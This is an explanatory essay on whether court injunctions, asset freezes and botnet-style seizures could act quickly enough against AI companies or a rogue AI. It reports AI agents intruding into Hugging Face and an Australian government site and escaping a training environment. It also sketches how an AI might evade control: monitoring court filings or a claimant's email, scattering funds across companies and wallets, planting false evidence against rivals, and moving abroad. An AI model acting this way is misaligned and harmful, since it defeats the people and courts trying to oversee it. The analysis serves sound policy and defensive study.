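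Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, and requested a preliminary injunction the same day, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Perplexity filed an opposition, Amazon replied, and outside groups submitted a brief. Law360's list of documents also includes supplementary briefs, Perplexity's request to postpone the hearing, and an order postponing it. In January, Amazon opposed the postponement, arguing that Perplexity's agent was still causing harm, according to Mealey's' *Amazon* (2026).

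Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on March 9, 2026, 125 days after the complaint. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She barred Perplexity's agents from password-protected parts of Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. She found irreparable harm, noting that Perplexity had made clear it would continue unless she stopped it, according to Search Engine Journal.

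Perplexity had told Judge Chesney that an injunction could make it lose users, momentum and its early lead in AI shopping. Chesney required no bond, and a defendant generally can't recover its losses from a wrongful injunction without one, so Perplexity might have had to bear those losses alone.

Amazon spent four months getting the injunction, but it never took effect. Chesney suspended it for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal to the Ninth Circuit. On March 16, the day before the injunction was due to start, the appeals court temporarily paused it in a brief order (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The court later extended the pause until it could decide the appeal.

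At the hearing on June 11, the appeals judges seemed sceptical of Perplexity's arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). But on August 4, exactly nine months after Amazon sued, they ruled in Perplexity's favour and vacated the injunction.

The decision depended on who had gained access to Amazon's computers. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They called Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person". The user's own browser communicated with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. The judges concluded that the user had gained access, with the assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading might make ordinary users criminals, since the same words apply in civil and criminal cases.

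They found that the rest of the four-part test favoured Perplexity as well. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from the digital rights group, had criticized Chesney for dealing with those requirements too briefly. Emergency rulings are faster partly because judges explain less in them, which also gives an appeals court less reasoning to rely on.

The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to these facts. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and left Amazon free to restrict access through its contracts with users. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray think the result might be different for a system whose own servers contacted a website directly.

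Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on September 10, according to the trade site Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), and the case returned to Chesney. She and the appeals judges had disagreed about a 1986 statute that wasn't written with AI agents in mind. While such questions remain open, a claimant will struggle to show that it will probably win.

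The decision creates another problem for the victim when nobody instructed the AI. A user had told Comet's assistant to shop, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July. If an agent is only a tool, the victim has to find a person who intentionally used it to get in. OpenAI would be more exposed than Perplexity because its agents contacted the victim's servers themselves, but it could reply that it never intended the intrusion. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, so it might give a judge a firmer basis for an injunction.

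### *Florida v. OpenAI*

Florida has asked for a much broader order. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, September 14, 2026).

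Two weeks later, on September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless an independent third party supplies safeguards and approves the work. According to the WLRN report *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, he also asks in the 39-page motion that OpenAI, among other things, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and stop presenting the chatbot as safe or as having human attributes.

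Much of the motion concerns AI agents that acted outside their limits. It describes the attack on Hugging Face and a June intrusion into an Australian government website. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10. For nearly three months, Australia could not have asked a court to stop OpenAI, because it didn't know OpenAI was involved. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack within days, but Uthmeier didn't file his motion until 78 days after the attack ended.

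He argues that he doesn't have to prove irreparable harm because Florida's consumer protection law expressly lets the state seek injunctions. He says he only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning. If the judge agrees, Florida will avoid the requirement that is hardest to meet when the feared disaster hasn't happened yet. The state would still have to connect OpenAI's model development to a breach of Florida law. That connection is easier to see for a misleading safety claim than for training a model that nobody has yet sold.

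The application is also vague. An order not to develop models without "third-party guardrails and approval" leaves open who would count as independent, what safeguards would be enough, and when fine-tuning an existing model becomes developing a new one. OpenAI could reasonably ask for these points to be clarified before a judge punished it for breaching the order. Uthmeier's request to stop the chatbot from using first-person language may also draw a free speech objection, and US judges are very reluctant to forbid speech before a trial.

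OpenAI has responded publicly that it had already paused training of its most capable models days before the motion, after an agent escaped a restricted training environment. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards, and that rules should cover the whole AI industry. A voluntary pause doesn't normally end a lawsuit, because the company could change its mind, but it does make an emergency harder to prove. In separate suits by private claimants over the same shooting, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable for a third party's crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

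The judge had probably not ruled by the middle of November, seven weeks after the motion. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a later overview of the state's cases, mentions the request but no decision. The case is in Highlands County, where Estrada took three and a half days to refuse the Republican Party's request. Estrada could refuse by telling the party to notify its opponents, whereas the judge in OpenAI's case has to consider a 39-page motion and any response OpenAI files.

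It is uncertain whether a Florida order could stop model development in California. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* notes that the state law behind the motion makes injunctions "effective throughout the state", and concludes that this one would probably have no force outside Florida. That phrase might only be meant to let one county's judge bind a company everywhere in Florida.

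US courts can sometimes order a defendant to act or stop acting outside the court's territory, because an injunction binds the defendant personally. The court first needs authority over the defendant for the specific claim. OpenAI's sales in Florida probably give the Highlands court authority over claims about those sales. But its research in San Francisco serves customers everywhere, and OpenAI could argue that Florida was trying to regulate lawful work in another state. A California court also wouldn't have to enforce a temporary Florida order as it would a final money judgment.

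The order could still have a wide practical effect if OpenAI complied rather than risk penalties in a large market. But OpenAI could also withdraw from Florida and continue training. The judge could write and enforce a restriction on ChatGPT accounts in Florida far more easily than a halt to research.

California, by contrast, has undisputed authority over OpenAI, which is based there, but has not requested an emergency order, as far as the reports show. On November 16, its attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, which had happened four months earlier. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and take any profits from its risky conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which avoids the question of who gained access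 to whose computers.

### Orders against Grok abroad

Courts outside the US have restrained an AI service more than once, and the main target has been Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and a Turkish court blocked some of its posts within about a day of their attracting attention. The court could act quickly partly because it only had to cut off access to specific content inside Turkey. Turkish courts also readily block online criticism of the president, so the example is weak evidence of how fast a court would protect people from a dangerous system.

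That September, a Hamburg court issued an interim injunction against xAI without an oral hearing, after Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received public money. German judges expect applicants to seek such an order within weeks of learning about the problem, and may refuse those who wait longer. American judges can also treat delay as a sign that the harm isn't urgent. This may weaken Uthmeier's request, because he first sued in June and asked for the injunction almost four months later.

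The closest parallel to the Florida request is a Dutch case. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. In late March, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop producing such pictures in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed. The court used summary proceedings, which let a Dutch judge hear both sides and issue an order without a full trial.

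Even so, roughly three months passed between the first wave of pictures and the order. That includes the weeks in which victims and campaigners discovered the problem and prepared a case, so it can't be compared directly with Amazon's 125-day wait, which is counted from when it filed its complaint. The Dutch order was also narrower than Florida's request. It left xAI free to run Grok and train its successor, and concerned a kind of output that a court could describe and a claimant could test by asking for a picture.

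### Once the defendant contests the order

Neither *Amazon v. Perplexity* nor *Florida v. OpenAI* tested the fastest procedure. Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, which requires notice, and Florida waited months before asking for anything urgent. Both defendants also operated openly and had an arguable right to do what they were doing. A judge would need much less time to decide that agents must stop using stolen passwords to access a hospital's servers. The judge might well issue a TRO against a known developer within a day, although a developer that cared about the damage would presumably have acted by then.

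An AI behind a company would try to make its case look like Perplexity's. It would have customers who had asked for the service, a plausible reading of an old statute, and lawyers to argue that stopping the service would ruin a legitimate business. It could also draft technical objections far faster than a judge could read them. Page limits would help, but the claimant would still have to answer each serious objection and the judge would have to consider it, which could delay a ruling.

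The claimant could ask for a TRO to keep things as they are until the judge decides on a preliminary injunction. With one ordinary extension, the TRO would last 28 days. At the pace of Amazon's case, it would expire 97 days before that decision. The gap should be smaller in practice, because Rule 65 gives the hearing priority when the TRO was issued without notice, and the defendant may agree to extend the TRO. But a judge who hurries has less time to understand the technology and may issue an order that an appeals court suspends a week later.

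If nobody restrains the AI during the 125 days, it could move its work to another company or country, and an injunction against the original company would then arrive too late to matter.

A contest doesn't always take months, as the TikTok case showed, and Anthropic won its injunction against the Department of Defense within weeks. In both cases, a private company was challenging a specific government act against it that took effect on a known date. Someone trying to stop a misaligned AI early would more often have to persuade a judge of a danger with no specific date, using evidence that the AI's company controlled.

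## Freezing assets before they move

A claimant who can't show that an AI is dangerous may still be able to show that the company behind it owes money or holds stolen property. That can be enough for an asset freeze, which a judge can order without understanding how the AI works. A company that can't spend its money would soon struggle to pay staff, buy chips or rent servers. But the freeze has to take effect before the assets leave, and an electronic payment can take seconds.

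### The English freezing order

Before 1975, English courts generally let a debtor do what it liked with its property until the creditor had won the case. The Court of Appeal changed this in two shipping disputes that year. In the second, *Mareva v International Bulkcarriers*, a company had chartered a ship and stopped paying for it, but still had money in a London bank. The court ordered the company not to take the money abroad. Lawyers called these orders Mareva injunctions until new court rules renamed them in 1999.

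An applicant must pass two main tests, which the US law firm Kilpatrick Townsend summarizes in *The Second Circuit Extends Grupo Mexicano to Bar Pre-judgment Asset Freezes*. It must have a good arguable case and show a serious risk that the defendant will move or use up its assets so that a later judgment would go unpaid. The judge must also think a freeze would be fair in the circumstances.

The first test, a good arguable case, is easier to pass than the American requirement of probable success, because such a case can have less than an even chance of winning. The risk to the assets is harder to prove. English judges want solid evidence, such as earlier dishonesty or a sudden unexplained transfer. They would probably not treat an AI's ability to empty an account in a second as evidence that its company intended to do so.

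An English freezing order usually covers assets only up to the value of the claim, so a company with £50 million that faces a £5 million claim can still spend the other £45 million. The standard wording also lets the defendant pay its lawyers, and a business can normally keep paying its ordinary bills. The order is meant to keep enough property in place to pay a judgment, and a judge won't normally use it to shut a company down.

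Most applicants ask for the order *ex parte* (without the defendant present), so they must tell the judge about facts that help the defendant. If an applicant leaves out such a fact, the judge can cancel the order, even if the full facts would have justified it. An AI could search the applicant's evidence for omissions within minutes of receiving it, though its lawyers would still have to wait for a hearing.

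The applicant also gives the usual undertaking in damages, a promise to compensate the defendant for a wrongful order. A judge may want a bank guarantee to back it.

### From the judge to the bank

A bank has to act on a freezing order before an account is blocked. The applicant's lawyers send the bank a copy, usually by email, and the bank's staff look for accounts that match the names in the order and block payments out of them. The bank must not knowingly help its customer break the order, and the applicant has to cover the bank's reasonable costs.

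Money can still be moved during these last steps. In *Customs and Excise v Barclays Bank* (2006), the British tax authority had obtained freezing orders against two companies and notified Barclays, their bank. Within hours, Barclays allowed more than £2 million to be paid out of their accounts. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that Barclays owed the tax authority no duty of care, so the authority couldn't recover the money by suing the bank for negligence. Banks have faster systems now, but someone still has to match the order to the right accounts. An AI that spread its money among companies with unrelated names would make that harder.

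### Why US courts usually refuse

A claimant who sues for an unpaid debt in a US federal court generally can't get a freeze of this kind. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in June 1999, in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, S. A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc.* Investment funds had bought notes, a kind of bond, from a Mexican holding company, and they sued for the whole debt after it missed an interest payment. They believed the company was close to insolvency and was handing its most valuable assets to Mexican creditors, which would leave nothing for the funds.

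The trial judge ordered the company not to transfer the assets. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he had no power to issue that order. The order was an injunction, a remedy from equity, which is the part of English law that developed in a separate court for cases where money damages weren't enough. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that federal judges have only the equity powers that English judges had when the United States was founded. Those judges did not freeze a debtor's property for a creditor who had not yet won a judgment. He thought Congress should create any new remedy the country needed.

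Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. The trial judge had found that the funds were "almost certain" to win and could not collect without a freeze, and Ginsburg thought equity could adapt to such a case. The US government had taken the same side, arguing that freezes were essential "in an age of easy global mobility of capital" (quoted in Okazaki 2026, a *Columbia Law Review* note). Okazaki adds that an estimated $194.6 trillion crossed national borders in 2024. The rule has not changed since 1999, although assets are now much easier to move.

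A federal appeals court in New York applied it again in 2026, in *Leadenhall Capital Partners v. Advantage Capital Holdings*. A borrower had defaulted, and the lender claimed that companies that had guaranteed the loan were selling off their assets. The trial judge froze the guarantors' property. According to Kilpatrick Townsend, the appeals court reversed the freeze because the lender had no security over that property and was seeking only money.

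There are several ways around the rule. A lender with a lien, a legal claim on specific property that secures a debt, can ask a judge to protect that property. A claimant with an equitable claim, such as a claim to recover particular money or property that the defendant wrongly holds, can do the same. A victim who can trace $5 million stolen by an AI to an account is therefore better placed to get a freeze than a supplier to whom an AI's company owes $5 million.

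Federal courts can also use the remedies of the state where they sit. The main one is attachment, in which a court officer seizes property, or orders a bank to hold it, before judgment. The conditions vary by state but often include a bond. The property usually has to be within the state, so an attachment in New York wouldn't reach a server in Nevada. If the claimant has a connection to England, an English court can also freeze assets there to support a lawsuit in another country.

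### When a regulator asks

The rule matters much less to US regulators. They usually allege fraud and ask the court to order the victims' money returned, which is a recognized ground for a freeze. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained many such orders *ex parte*, often with a receiver appointed to take control of the company on the court's behalf.

An asset freeze can bind many companies besides the defendants' banks. The FTC alleged that Accelerated Debt Settlement, an Arizona business, and its affiliates had posed as banks and government agencies and taken at least $104 million from people in debt. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order with Asset Freeze* (2025), dated July 14, 2025, required banks, payment processors, insurers and data storage companies, including cloud providers, to hold the defendants' assets and records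 as soon as they actually knew of the order. They then had three days to send the FTC a sworn statement of what they held.

The defendants had five days to disclose their foreign assets and bring them to the United States. They also could not start or run another company without first telling the FTC its name, address, managers and planned business. This clause would be useful against an AI that could register companies faster than lawyers could name them in court papers. But it would work only if the humans who sign the registration papers know about the order and obey it.

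The receiver could dismiss directors, change the locks and passwords, disconnect computers from the internet, and suspend the business if it couldn't continue legally and profitably. These powers go much further than an English freezing order. They would remove an AI's company from the control of whoever had been running it and give the receiver a reason to examine its computers, which might reveal that the human directors had never held the important passwords.

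Recovering the money took longer. In March 2026 the three individual defendants agreed to settle, and one of them, Jeffrey Lakes, had to hand over assets worth about $12.6 million. On October 14, exactly 15 months after the freeze, the court entered a default judgment of $106.8 million against the companies, according to Collection Industry News' *Court Permanently Shuts Down Illegal Debt Relief Operation* (2026). Sheppard's *Arizona Court Permanently Bars Debt Relief Companies And Telemarketing* (2026) gives a slightly higher judgment and a deadline of another 365 days for the receiver to sell what the companies own. Lakes's assets equal about an eighth of the $104 million. Much of the rest had presumably been spent on wages, advertising and personal expenses long before the FTC went to court, so no freeze could have preserved it.

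The judges in three other FTC cases acted within days of the complaint:

| Company | Complaint | Freeze | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda Benefit Services | June 24, 2024 | June 24, 2024 | Same day |
| American Tax Service | October 6, 2025 | October 7, 2025 | 1 day |
| McDonnell & Associates | November 2, 2026 | November 5, 2026 | 3 days |

The Panda dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2024), and those for American Tax Service come from the FTC's *[Proposed] Preliminary Injunction* (2025). American Tax Service's operators agreed in 2026 to surrender nearly $10 million in cash and assets, according to ConsumerAffairs' *The FTC and Nevada secure a $10 million fraud settlement*. All three applications succeeded, so they don't show how often judges refuse or ask for more evidence.

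In the newest case, McDonnell & Associates allegedly posed as a law firm and collected more than $20 million in debts that people often did not owe. Blessing reports in *The FTC says fake law firms collected more than $20 million* that the operation began in March 2021 or earlier. The judge needed three days, a tiny part of the more than five and a half years it took to respond to the alleged fraud.

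The FTC's power to freeze assets is also limited. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the statute the FTC mainly uses for injunctions doesn't let it recover money for consumers. The agency now also relies on a second statute, which covers breaches of particular rules, such as those on telemarketing and on impersonating a business or government body. An AI that sold software honestly would break none of these rules, so the FTC would have little ground to freeze its profits, whatever the AI planned to do with them.

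The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, asks for similar orders when it suspects fraud against investors. A 2023 case shows why an applicant's duty of disclosure matters. That July, the SEC obtained an *ex parte* freeze and a receiver against the Utah crypto company DEBT Box after its lawyers told the judge that the defendants were moving assets abroad. The judge later found that the lawyers had misled him. He lifted the freeze, and in 2024 he ordered the SEC to pay about $1.8 million in legal fees and costs. An AI that could plant false evidence of a transfer might similarly get a judge to freeze the assets of a rival or an innocent company.

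### Bank transfers and the FBI

In the fastest large freezing programme in the United States, a team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center asks banks to hold stolen money without first going to a judge. The FBI calls this procedure the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The victim reports the transfer, the team sends the details to its contact at the bank that received the money, and the bank decides whether to block the account. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes these steps. Prosecutors may later go to court for an order that returns the money.

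In 2025 the team pursued 3,900 cases, in which thieves had tried to take $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The rate was 61% for transfers within the United States and works out to 52% for international ones, which is surprisingly close given that the FBI has to work through the Treasury and foreign police.

These rates cover only the cases the team took on. The same centre received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The $679 million is about 3% of that total. Many of the other victims probably reported too late or had paid in a form that no bank could stop. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses.

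Stolen money sometimes stays in an account for a while. In August 2025, the buyers of a house wired over $449,000 to a thief who was impersonating their lawyers. The real lawyers tried separately to contact the receiving bank, without success. When the FBI's team contacted the bank, the full amount was still there and on hold. Earlier that year, a freeze for a victim in Missouri had alerted a bank to one account. When a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account a few weeks later, that bank warned the sending bank, which recalled the payment. The second freeze was quick because investigators had already identified the account.

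The FBI also says that criminals who take over a victim's bank account may send 50 or more payments at the same time to accounts at several banks. An AI could easily do the same, because software can make 50 payments almost as easily as one. But the people trying to stop the payments have to contact every bank that receives them.

### Coins held by unknown people

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin can be sent without going through a bank. Anyone who knows the secret key to a wallet, which works roughly like an account, can send its coins to another wallet within minutes. The owner may never have given anyone a name. But every transfer appears on a public ledger called a blockchain, so investigators can often follow the coins even when they don't know who has them.

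English judges have adapted to this by granting freezing orders against unidentified defendants. They first did so in *CMOC v Persons Unknown*, a fraud case reported in 2018, according to Fieldfisher's *Bitcoin held to be property*. The best-known crypto case, *AA v Persons Unknown*, followed in December 2019. Hackers had encrypted a Canadian insurance company's files and demanded a ransom. The company's insurer, an English firm, paid them bitcoin worth $950,000, according to Hill Dickinson's *Cryptocurrencies recognised as property by the Commercial Court*, and then hired investigators to trace the coins.

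The investigators traced 96 of the roughly 109 bitcoins to an account at the exchange Bitfinex. The insurer asked for a proprietary injunction, which protects particular property that the claimant says it owns. The judge first had to decide whether bitcoin could be property. English law traditionally recognized physical things and enforceable rights, such as a debt, as property, and bitcoin is neither. He decided that it was property and granted the injunction against the hackers, the unknown holder of the coins and the exchange. Parliament confirmed his view of bitcoin in a 2025 statute.

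The High Court's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020) identifies the hackers by the dates of their demands, October 10 and 11, 2019. When the judge ruled on December 13, about nine weeks later, most of the ransom was still at the exchange, which suggests that criminals don't always move coins as fast as they could. The exchange mattered more than the hackers because it had an address and could block the account. If an AI held the key to a wallet without any human involved, an order against "persons unknown" might not describe anyone, but it could still bind the exchange.

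Later claimants obtained similar orders. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), the victims of an investment fraud got a worldwide freezing order and an order for information from two exchanges. Winning at trial can be harder. Fabrizio D'Aloia, an Italian engineer who said fraudsters had taken his crypto, obtained an injunction in 2022. It became famous because the judge let him serve the papers through a blockchain. But he lost his claim against the Thai exchange Bitkub at trial. In 2024 the trial judge accepted that stablecoins could be property, but found that D'Aloia hadn't proved that his own had reached the wallet in question.

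Unlike most cryptocurrencies, a stablecoin has a central issuer, a company that promises to exchange each token for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The large issuers can block any wallet, which stops its holder from transferring the tokens. Tether, the biggest, often does this when police ask, without a court order. Circle, its main competitor, has generally waited for a legal instruction. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law due to take effect by January 2027, will require issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order.

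Stablecoins can be easier for a defender to freeze than money in a bank account, because the issuer can block a token in any country, however many times it has changed hands, without the cooperation of a foreign bank. But a holder who expects a freeze can sell stablecoins within minutes for bitcoin, which has no issuer that could block it.

### The Bybit theft

In the largest crypto theft on record, hackers took about 500,000 ether, worth roughly $1.4 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, so courts could not hope to scare the thieves into returning it.

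Bybit noticed almost at once and announced the theft within hours. Even so, the thieves had laundered at least $160 million, about 11%, in the first 48 hours, according to an estimate in CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, from a Washington think tank. By March 4, eleven days after the theft, they had converted 83% of the ether into bitcoin and spread it over 6,954 wallets. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published these figures, and ForkLog (2025) reported them. He published an update in April, also reported by ForkLog (2025):

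| Status of the stolen ether | March 4, 2025 | April 21, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Still traceable | 77% | 68.6% |
| No longer traceable | 20% | 27.6% |
| Frozen | 3% | 3.8% |

Bybit has an interest in making the recovery look good, but anyone can check much of its account on the blockchain. Two months after the theft, investigators could still trace more than two thirds of the money, worth nearly $1 billion, but couldn't freeze it. About $54 million had been frozen. Tether blocked $181,000 in its own tokens within about a day, but could do little more because the thieves had taken ether.

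Zhou said in March that the following weeks would be critical, because the thieves would try to cash out through exchanges and dealers, who might be able to freeze the coins. Over the next seven weeks, the frozen share rose by less than one percentage point. An injunction on the afternoon of the theft would probably have made little difference, mainly because no bank, exchange or issuer controlled most of the coins.

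### A model of the race

A simple formula shows when speed does matter. Suppose that a defendant's holdings leave an account gradually, and that half of whatever remains goes in each period h, the half-life. If the response time is T, the share left when the freeze takes effect is

2^(−T/h).

With a response time of three days, a freeze would save 81% of a balance with a half-life of ten days, but only about 0.02% of one with a half-life of six hours. For a $10 million balance, those shares are $8.1 million and about $2,400.

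| Response time | Half-life 10 days | Half-life 1 day | Half-life 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 97% | 89% |
| 1 day | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| 3 days | 81% | 12.5% | 0.02% |
| 14 days | 38% | 0.006% | Practically nothing |

To save 90% of the money, the response must come within about 15% of the half-life. That allows a day and a half if the half-life is ten days, but only 55 minutes if it is six hours. No *ex parte* application could meet the second deadline unless detection, evidence and a judge were all already in place.

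If the money's half-life is ten days, the 14-day response in the first section's invented example would save 38% of it. A ruling within the hour would raise that only to 41%, while cutting detection from five days to one instead would raise it to 50%. Victims may therefore gain more from banks reporting odd transfers immediately than from courts sitting at night.

Money is rarely moved at the steady rate the formula assumes. A defendant who learns of the application can move everything in a single payment, so the half-life may be ten days before notice and a few seconds afterwards. An AI that monitored court filings, or had access to the claimant's email, could defeat a freeze that would otherwise have arrived in plenty of time.

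The Bybit figures don't fit a constant half-life either. North Korea's hackers made 20% of the money untraceable in eleven days. With a constant half-life, about 70% would have been untraceable by April 21, but under 28% was. The hackers may have struggled to launder so much money with so many people watching. An AI with even more money would face the same difficulty, but one that moved small amounts would not.

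The formula also assumes that someone can carry out the order. If only a share c of the assets is with an intermediary that will obey, the freeze catches

c × 2^(−T/h).

A company that keeps 70% of its money in banks and 30% in its own bitcoin wallet has a c of 0.7. With a ten-day half-life, a freeze after three days would catch 57% of the total. For most of the Bybit money, c was close to zero, so the response time hardly mattered.

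### What a freeze can catch

Holdings differ in both respects. The times below are rough estimates for a holder who is trying to be quick:

| Asset | Who can carry out the freeze | Time needed to move or sell it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Land registry, or the buyer's lawyers | Weeks or months |
| Servers and chips | Receiver or court officer | Days or weeks |
| Listed shares | Broker | Seconds to sell, about a day to receive the cash |
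| Bank balance | Bank | Seconds to days |
| Coins at an exchange | Exchange | Minutes |
| Stablecoins | Issuer | Minutes or less |
| Self-held bitcoin or ether | Only the holder | Minutes |

A court has the best chance of freezing land in time, because buyers normally check the register before paying and buildings can't be moved abroad. The operators of IM Mastery Academy, who according to the FTC used false claims to sell courses on trading, agreed in 2026 to give up assets worth nearly $90 million. The FTC's *Lead Defendants in the IM Mastery Academy MLM Scheme* lists eight luxury homes, 13 building plots, 19 cars and a yacht. The homes and plots were still available to surrender after a year of litigation, though the assets came to less than 7.5% of the more than $1.2 billion the scheme had taken in since 2018.

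Bank balances and shares are easy to move, but a bank or broker can block the transfer. The success of a freeze depends on the claimant finding the account in time, as the FBI's results show. An exchange can also block transfers of the cryptocurrency it holds, but the owner can withdraw it at any hour, and the exchange may be in a country that ignores foreign court orders.

A court cannot directly freeze coins in a self-held wallet. A judge can order a person to hand over the key and punish a refusal, but that threat does not work on software. The court has another chance when the holder wants to spend the coins. An AI with $100 million in bitcoin might need an exchange to convert it into dollars, or a supplier willing to accept it, and a court could give orders to either. How well such orders work depends on how many suppliers ask where the money came from.

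For an AI that wants computing power, the hardware may be the most important asset, and it is slow to move. A data centre depends on a large power supply and usually has an identifiable owner. A judge could issue an order within a day forbidding its sale or removal. But a freezing order doesn't normally require anyone to switch the chips off, so they could keep running where they are. The usual exception for business expenses could even let the company keep paying for electricity. To stop the machines, the claimant would need an injunction against using them, or a receiver with the authority and passwords to shut down the business.

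## Seizing domains and servers from an unknown operator

Since 2010, companies and the US government have used lawsuits to disable botnets without knowing who ran them. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals use to send spam or steal passwords. The lawsuits work because most botnets depend on ordinary businesses. The hijacked computers have to contact a server for instructions. A hosting company rents out that server, and a registry keeps the records that link its domain name to its address. A judge can give orders to both businesses even if the operator rented from them under a false name. These cases are probably the closest courts have come to dealing with an AI that has no known operator.

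### Suing a John Doe

The claimant sues "John Does", a placeholder for people it can't identify, and asks the court to seal the case so that the operator can't read about it and move. With the complaint, the lawyers apply for an *ex parte* TRO. Their evidence comes mostly from investigators, who list the servers and domains under oath and explain how the botnet uses them. The judge applies the usual four-part test, which claimants rarely struggle to meet in these cases because the harm is already happening and nobody has a right to run software on hijacked computers.

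The claimant then delivers the order to every registry and hosting company at nearly the same time, because the operator could use any server still online to send the infected computers to a new address. The registries change their records so that the domains lead to a server run by the claimant, called a sinkhole. The infected computers get no useful instructions from the sinkhole, but each contact reveals the computer's internet address, which the claimant can pass to the owner's internet provider.

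The claimant notifies the defendants only after this. Nobody knows where they live, so judges allow notice by email and by publication on a website. Operators rarely respond, since doing so could reveal who they are. The court can then extend the order with a preliminary injunction and end the case with a default judgment, which may transfer the domains permanently.

### Waledac

Microsoft brought the first well-known case of this kind in 2010, against a botnet called Waledac. Waledac had infected hundreds of thousands of computers and could send more than 1.5 billion spam emails a day, according to Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets*. Microsoft filed its complaint on February 22, after what it called "months of investigation". A federal judge in Virginia, where the .com registry operator has its headquarters, granted a temporary restraining order (TRO) the same day and cut off 277 domains.

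The order alone wasn't enough, because Waledac's computers could also pass instructions directly to one another. Microsoft and outside researchers had to disrupt those connections by technical means, which didn't depend on any registry. Three days after the operation began, Microsoft reported that it had cut off the vast majority of the infected computers. *DNS Abuse*, a set of slides by Boscovich, one of the company's lawyers, puts the number at between 70,000 and 90,000.

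The operators knew about the lawsuit. Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) describes how they tried to overload the computers of the law firm that had filed it and threatened a researcher who had worked on the case. They never appeared in court. On October 27, about eight months after the complaint, the judge granted a default judgment and ordered the domains transferred to Microsoft.

The malicious software stayed on the infected computers, though it no longer received instructions. Microsoft counted nearly 64,000 infected internet addresses in late July 2010 and just over 58,000 at the end of August. At that rate, cleaning up the rest would have taken most of a year.

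Waledac stayed quiet for months, but a new botnet called Kelihos soon appeared with much of the same code. Microsoft went to court against Kelihos in September 2011, and new versions followed. US authorities dismantled it in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested a Russian programmer, Peter Levashov. He later pleaded guilty, and prosecutors said he had run Waledac too. The court had taken away his Waledac domains in less than a day, but he kept running botnets for another seven years.

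### Coreflood

The US government went further in April 2011 against Coreflood, a program that recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. Coreflood had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. The government filed a civil complaint against 13 John Does on April 11, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The judge issued a temporary restraining order on April 12, and the government seized five servers that day, along with domains from a list of 29.

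Coreflood kept running and collecting information when it couldn't reach a server, so disconnecting the servers would not have stopped the theft. The government therefore asked the judge for permission to replace the criminals' servers with its own. Infected computers regularly requested instructions, and the substitute servers answered with a command to stop. Coreflood started again whenever someone restarted the computer, but it then requested instructions and received the same command.

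The judge allowed the government to send the command only to computers in the United States, and the government promised not to look at anything stored on them. Owners could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood.

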